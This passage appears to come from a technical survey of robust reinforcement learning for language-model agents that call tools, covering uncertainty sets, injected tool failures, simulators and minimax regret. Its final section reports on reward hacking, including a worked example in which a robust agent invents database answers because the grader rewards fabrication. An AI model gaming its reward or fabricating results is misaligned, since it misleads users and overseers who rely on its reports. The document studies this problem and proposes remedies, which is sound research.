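In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) define the state as the condition of the environment, the interaction history, and the task. The actions are messages to the user and tool calls. The agent can't see the whole state because it reads only what its tools return, not, for example, the entire database behind them. A common simplification, used in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is to treat the task and the history as the state. The transition kernel then gives the probability of each possible reply to an action, and the next state adds the action and the reply to the history.

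The designer also has to decide how long a step is. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token could count as an action. Most transitions would then only add a token to the text, and no deployment shift could alter them. A TV set of radius 0.08 at every token would still let the adversary ruin a 1,000-token message almost every time. *Agent Lightning* (2025) avoids this problem by defining one action as everything the model writes in a single call. Each transition is then one reply from a tool or user, the part of the process that can change after training.

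A further difficulty comes from how these agents learn. The robust Bellman equation needs the value of each possible next state, but a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not estimate values. It runs several attempts at the same task and scores each one by

(its reward − the mean reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Language-model agents often receive a reward only at the end of a task, when a verifier checks the result. We can tell from this reward whether an attempt went better than the others, but not how much lower the reward would have been if the third tool call had failed. To estimate that, a robust method would have to train a value network or continue the task from different tool replies. It would also lack the guarantees that hold in the tabular case, because the same history hardly ever occurs twice.

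### A tool that fails more often after deployment

Suppose an agent must make ten tool calls to change a customer's order. Each call fails 2% of the time in training and 10% of the time in deployment, independently of the others. In quick mode, one failure cancels the order. In safe mode, the agent can retry each failed call once, and only a failed retry cancels the order. Finishing earns a reward of 1 in quick mode and 0.8 in safe mode, because safe mode is slower. A cancelled order earns 0, and there is no discounting.

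To include the change from 2% to 10%, the uncertainty set must have a radius of at least 0.08 in TV, about 0.084 in KL or about 0.33 in χ². The table gives the expected reward of each mode.

| Environment | Quick mode | Safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 2% failures | 0.817 | 0.797 |
| Deployment, 10% failures | 0.349 | 0.723 |
| Worst case in the KL or χ² set | 0.349 | 0.723 |
| Worst case in the TV set | 0.349 | 0.340 |

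An agent given ordinary training chooses quick mode, which earns less than half as much as safe mode after deployment. An agent trained on the KL or χ² set chooses safe mode. An agent trained on the TV set still chooses quick mode, even though that set also contains the deployed kernel.

A total-variation adversary can send the agent straight to a cancelled order, without the error message that would let it try again. Under this adversary, a call in safe mode succeeds at once with probability 0.90, or on the second try with probability 0.02 × 0.90, for a total of 0.918. Ten calls succeed with probability 0.425, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.340. The robust value is still a valid guarantee, but the agent has prepared for a kind of failure that makes retrying pointless. The designer could prevent this by letting the adversary move probability only between replies the tool can give.

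That restriction is a drawback if the tool starts to fail in a new way. Suppose an update makes it return out-of-date records that look normal, which never happened in training. This reply has zero nominal probability, so a KL or χ² set of any finite radius excludes models in which it occurs, even at a rate of one in a million. A TV set of radius 0.08 allows it at any rate up to 8%, unless the designer has ruled it out. But any text is a possible reply, so an unrestricted TV set also allows whichever reply would mislead the agent most.

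A designer who suspects a particular error can add it to the training environment at a low rate. If 0.1% of training replies are out of date, a KL radius of about 0.27 covers a rise to 8%. This approach works only for errors that someone has thought of. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains agents to repair failed tool calls, lists partial outages and changing tools among the problems that may arise in real deployments but are missing from its training data.

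### Failures that persist

In practice, tool failures often cluster. Suppose instead that the tool is down throughout 10% of deployed episodes and works perfectly in the rest. The first call still fails 10% of the time, but quick mode is now the better choice, earning 0.90 against 0.72 for safe mode, because repeating a call during an outage is useless.

A radius based on that failure rate does not cover this change. In training, a repeated call fails 2% of the time. During an outage it always fails, so the kernel for the repeated call moves by 0.98 in TV distance, while the kernel for the first call moves by only 0.08. Raising the radius to 0.98 everywhere would cover outages but would also let the adversary break every tool at almost every step. A realistic uncertainty set would couple the calls within an episode, and robust problems with coupled sets are hard to solve in general.

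Chen, Nguyen and colleagues directly choose whether tool failures persist. In some episodes of *Bench2Robust*, the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In others, the environment blocks one tool throughout, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In a third group, the environment blocks every useful tool, so the agent should stop and report the problem.

### Saved sandboxes as generative samplers

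A generative sampler for a language-model agent would take any history and tool call and sample a reply to that call. The text of the history is easy to restore, but the files, databases and running programs must also be restored to their state at that point. Agents that write software usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that engineers can save and restore.

According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), restoring a saved state with ordinary files means the tool has to restart from scratch each time, so the agent either explores fewer alternatives or uses much more time and memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a system that restores a sandbox within milliseconds and can start many copies from one saved point. At one millisecond each, 100,000 restorations would take under two minutes, excluding the tools' running time. That would be enough to study one action after one history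 closely, but an agent meets far too many histories to do this for all of them.

If nothing in a sandbox depends on chance or timing, all copies of it give the same reply to the same action. The nominal kernel is then deterministic, and a KL or χ² set around it contains no other kernel. *UProp* (2025), a paper on how uncertainty builds up over an agent's decisions, assumes that replies are deterministic once the earlier decisions are fixed. To represent a tool that fails 2% of the time, engineers have to add the failures to the sandbox themselves.

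This has an advantage, because they then know the nominal probabilities and need to estimate only the values. Suppose they make a tool return a correct record with probability 0.96, a timeout with probability 0.03 and an out-of-date record with probability 0.01. They save the sandbox before the reply and run the agent many times to the end after each one, finding success rates of 90%, 60% and 20%. The nominal value is

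0.96 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.884

With a TV radius of 0.08 and only these three replies allowed, the worst row is (0.88, 0.03, 0.09) and the value is 0.828. Training could weight the runs by these probabilities, so that an out-of-date record counts nine times as much as before. With few runs per reply, the estimated value would be too low on average, because the adversary would shift probability to whichever reply happened to look worst. Branching at every call would also take a lot of compute, since three replies to each of ten calls give 59,049 paths.

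### Live services and people

Restoring a sandbox does not recall an email or reverse a payment, and an outside service keeps its own state. *ParaAgent* (2026) calls live services impractical for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. It replaces them with a simulator built around a language model trained on 241,949 real pairs of requests and replies. The simulator checks that each request is valid, generates a reply, and stores it for reuse. This saves money, but repeating a request returns the same stored reply, which gives no information about how often the real tool fails.

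Other simulators rely on a language model's general knowledge. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) trains agents this way without access to the real tools or their data. Such a simulator can accept any history, so it comes closest to the sampler that the theory assumes. However, it samples replies from its own kernel, and *PlanU* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, warns that a language model used this way can produce incorrect transitions. If the simulator's kernel is wrong, an uncertainty set centred on it may exclude the kernel of the deployment environment.

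The same problem is harder with people, because an experimenter can't reset a customer's memory and ask a question again. Chen, Nguyen, et al. and Chen, Cai, et al. therefore both use language models to simulate the users. The designer can replay these conversations as often as needed, but has no measured distance between simulated and real customers to use in setting the radius of the uncertainty set.

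### Agents trained with injected failures

As of December 2026, no published work appears to train a language-model agent for the worst case over an explicit set of transition kernels. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses a KL set over dynamics, but its tests are on control problems such as flying a quadrotor with a load. The closest work on language-model agents adds failures to training and improves average performance over those failures.

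Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on retail tasks and tested it on 402 other tasks. During training, only 60% of calls to unblocked tools returned a clean reply. The rest failed in one of nine ways, including timeouts, changed data formats and false information. They also tried a method without training, giving the model written advice on alternative tools and when to retry, along with recovery rates from earlier episodes. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the benchmark's original tools.

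| Agent | No failures | Injected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 |
| With advice | 65.3 | 36.9 |
| After training | 64.5 | 26.4 |
| After training, with advice | 63.9 | 40.8 |

The advice helped more than the training, and the two together helped most. The benefit carried over to milder conditions. When 90% of replies were clean, the original model completed 49.0% of tasks and the trained model with advice completed 61.4%. However, each trained model comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

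The design may also teach agents to retry too much. After two injected failures in a row, the next call to an unblocked tool always works, but a real service may still fail on the third attempt. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to limit it by reducing the reward for repeated calls.

Chen, Cai and colleagues train agents with noise from both simulated users and tools. The users can be vague, change their minds or include irrelevant details, and the tools can return errors, incomplete results or misleading ones. At most half of the attempts at a task contain noise. They increase the noise when success rates with and without it differ by less than five percentage points. They also compare noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so that an agent isn't penalised merely for getting a faulty tool. On noisy retail tasks, a model with eight billion parameters succeeded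 36.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% after the same kind of training without noise and 24.1% before either kind of training.

Agents may tolerate simple noise during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) randomly made tools report that they were unavailable. An error rate of 10% slowed learning and made it less stable, but changed the final success rate only slightly. *PALADIN* (2025) instead uses supervised learning on more than 50,000 examples of agents recovering from failures. *GenEnv* (2025) trains the environment generator as well as the agent, but rewards the generator for producing tasks of a target difficulty. None of these methods searches for the worst-case transition kernel, so a rare combination of failures can have little influence on what the agent learns.

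### Robustness to other changes

Several recent methods apply worst-case ideas to language models but protect against something other than changed transitions. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, work on the mix of prompts. Panaganti also led the work on RFQI. The method sorts mathematics problems into groups according to how often the model has recently solved them, then trains against an adversary that chooses the weight q_b of each group b:

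min over the model of [ max over q of Σ_b q_b × (average loss on group b) ]

The adversary gives more weight to problems the model still gets wrong, and the groups change as the model improves. A separate version leaves the prompts unchanged and gives harder groups more attempts. Its analysis suggests making the number of attempts proportional to the square root of the variance. On models of three sizes, each version raised average accuracy, measured as the share of problems solved within eight attempts, by about 9% to 13% relative to GRPO. For an agent, changing the weights of prompts corresponds to changing the mix of starting tasks, but not how the tools behave.

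Robust alignment methods address shifts in human preferences. In standard preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, place a KL, χ² or Wasserstein uncertainty set around the distribution of this data, so that the model also does well for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. Duality again simplifies the problem, so the KL version only reweights the examples and the χ² version searches for one number. Their guarantees assume linear rewards and sufficiently varied data. The method treats a whole answer as one decision, so its uncertainty set contains no transitions between tool calls.

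Compressing a model changes the policy itself. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a small model to shop on WebShop, a simulated online store, and then removed 20% of the channels in its feed-forward layers. Its success rate fell from 57.0% to 2.3%. Small errors add up over a task of up to 15 steps. If every episode used all 15, a 19% chance at each step of taking an action that ruins the episode would produce a drop of that size.

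Their method, SPrPO, adds random noise to the same channels during training, with less noise where performance is more sensitive. This raised the success rate to 12.4% with pruning and 60.0% without it. When they stored the weights at a lower precision of six bits each, the SPrPO model succeeded 55.7% of the time and the ordinary one 45.2%. SPrPO aims for good performance with high probability over random perturbations. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried perturbations chosen to increase the loss, but had to weaken them to keep training stable. Even then, the resulting model did worse than the ordinary one, succeeding 52.3% of the time before pruning and 0.6% after it.

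### Arguments for and against an explicit set

An explicit uncertainty set would give the company a limit it can check after deployment. If it trains an agent for failure rates of up to 10%, it can count how often calls fail. At a true rate of 10%, it should expect about 100 failures in 1,000 independent calls, so 130 would be strong evidence that the rate exceeds the limit. An agent trained on noise from another language model may be just as robust, but nobody can say which failure rates its training prepared it for.

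The designer can also use the radius to choose how much ordinary performance to give up. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* shows that the gap between a policy's nominal and robust values grows at most in proportion to the square root of the KL radius. Quadrupling a small radius therefore about doubles the bound on that gap.

The main objection is that the designer doesn't know the right radius. The designer can use logs to see how an established tool's failure rate has varied, but a new tool has no logs, and the distance between probability distributions is hard to estimate when replies are free text. A language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so two distributions over replies can be far apart in TV distance even when the replies are equally useful. The designer would have to group replies by meaning first, and the guarantee would then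 depend on that grouping.

Rectangular sets also give pessimistic estimates for long tasks. If any call can end in a state worth 0, a TV radius of 0.08 limits the worst-case success rate over 50 calls to 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. If handing the task to a person at the start gives a reward of 0.1, the robust agent hands over every such task, including those it would almost certainly finish.

There is also some direct evidence that worst-case training can cause trouble for language models, though it concerns noisy rewards. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a model using the lowest of several value estimates for each token, as a comparison for their own method. Its average accuracy across seven tests was 36.2% after training on science questions, compared with 37.3% for the standard method PPO, and 36.0% after training on mathematics, compared with 34.7% for PPO. On unfamiliar tasks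 it often wrote long, incoherent answers, and Zhu and colleagues could not report dialogue results for it. These results suggest a risk of excessive pessimism, but they can't show how a robust MDP would perform, because taking the lowest of several value estimates is not the same as finding the worst kernel in a set.

### Wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals

An agent can earn a high reward while missing the intended goal, like the robot arm that opened drawers but strained its joints. Optimizing for the worst case over transitions does not correct this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained four models with GRPO on imperfect rewards and compared those rewards with a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. After training, there was a gap between the two that the original models had not shown.

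Robust training can make a bad reward more harmful. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer from the database, 0 for an honest report that the database is unavailable, and 1 for an invented answer 95% of the time. If the database fails 2% of the time, looking up the answer and reporting any failure has an expected reward of 0.98, so the ordinary agent does that. If the uncertainty set allows failure rates up to 10%, the worst-case expected reward for looking it up is 0.90. Inventing the answer still has an expected reward of 0.95 because it does not use the database, so the robust agent invents it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes such silent failures as worse than honest ones, which other people or programs can correct. Its remedy is a second model that checks the agent's claims against the tool outputs.

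An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in new situations but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the optimum may therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. In two of the paper's three simulated environments, domain randomisation led to this kind of failure unless about 10% or more of the training mazes separated the two goals.

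Training for the worst case may not help when some environments are unsolvable. If some mazes have no path to the cheese, every policy earns 0 in them, so the lowest value is the same for a mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested adversaries that selected the mazes with the lowest return. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes these adversaries kept were unsolvable, and the agents failed even on ordinary ones. A small uncertainty set can avoid this problem by leaving out impossible environments. But if the set includes an outage of all tools, an objective that uses only the lowest value over whole environments has the same problem.

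Their alternative is minimax regret, which trains the policy to minimise its largest regret across environments. A policy's regret in an environment is the best achievable return there minus the policy's own return. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one. The mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting such mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

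In the order-changing example, suppose the failure rate could be 2%, 10% or 100%. Both modes earn 0 when every call fails, so comparing their lowest values doesn't separate them. Regret does. A mode's regret in an environment is how much less it earns than the better mode there. The largest regret is 0.723 − 0.349 = 0.374 for quick mode, at a 10% failure rate, and 0.817 − 0.797 = 0.020 for safe mode, at 2%, so safe mode is the minimax-regret choice.

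Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can observe which environment it is in, any policy within ε of the best minimax regret is also within ε of the best expected return under every mix of the environments considered. In practice, the adversary has to find the informative environments and estimate the best achievable return in each. In a task with keys and chests, one method estimated the best return from the highest return the agent had reached. The agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimates were poor and domain randomisation gave better results. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' blocked-tool episodes would make the estimate easier, because the designer knows whether a working path remains. Minimax regret also requires a reliable reward in the rare environments that separate the two goals, so it would not correct a grader that accepts invented answers.
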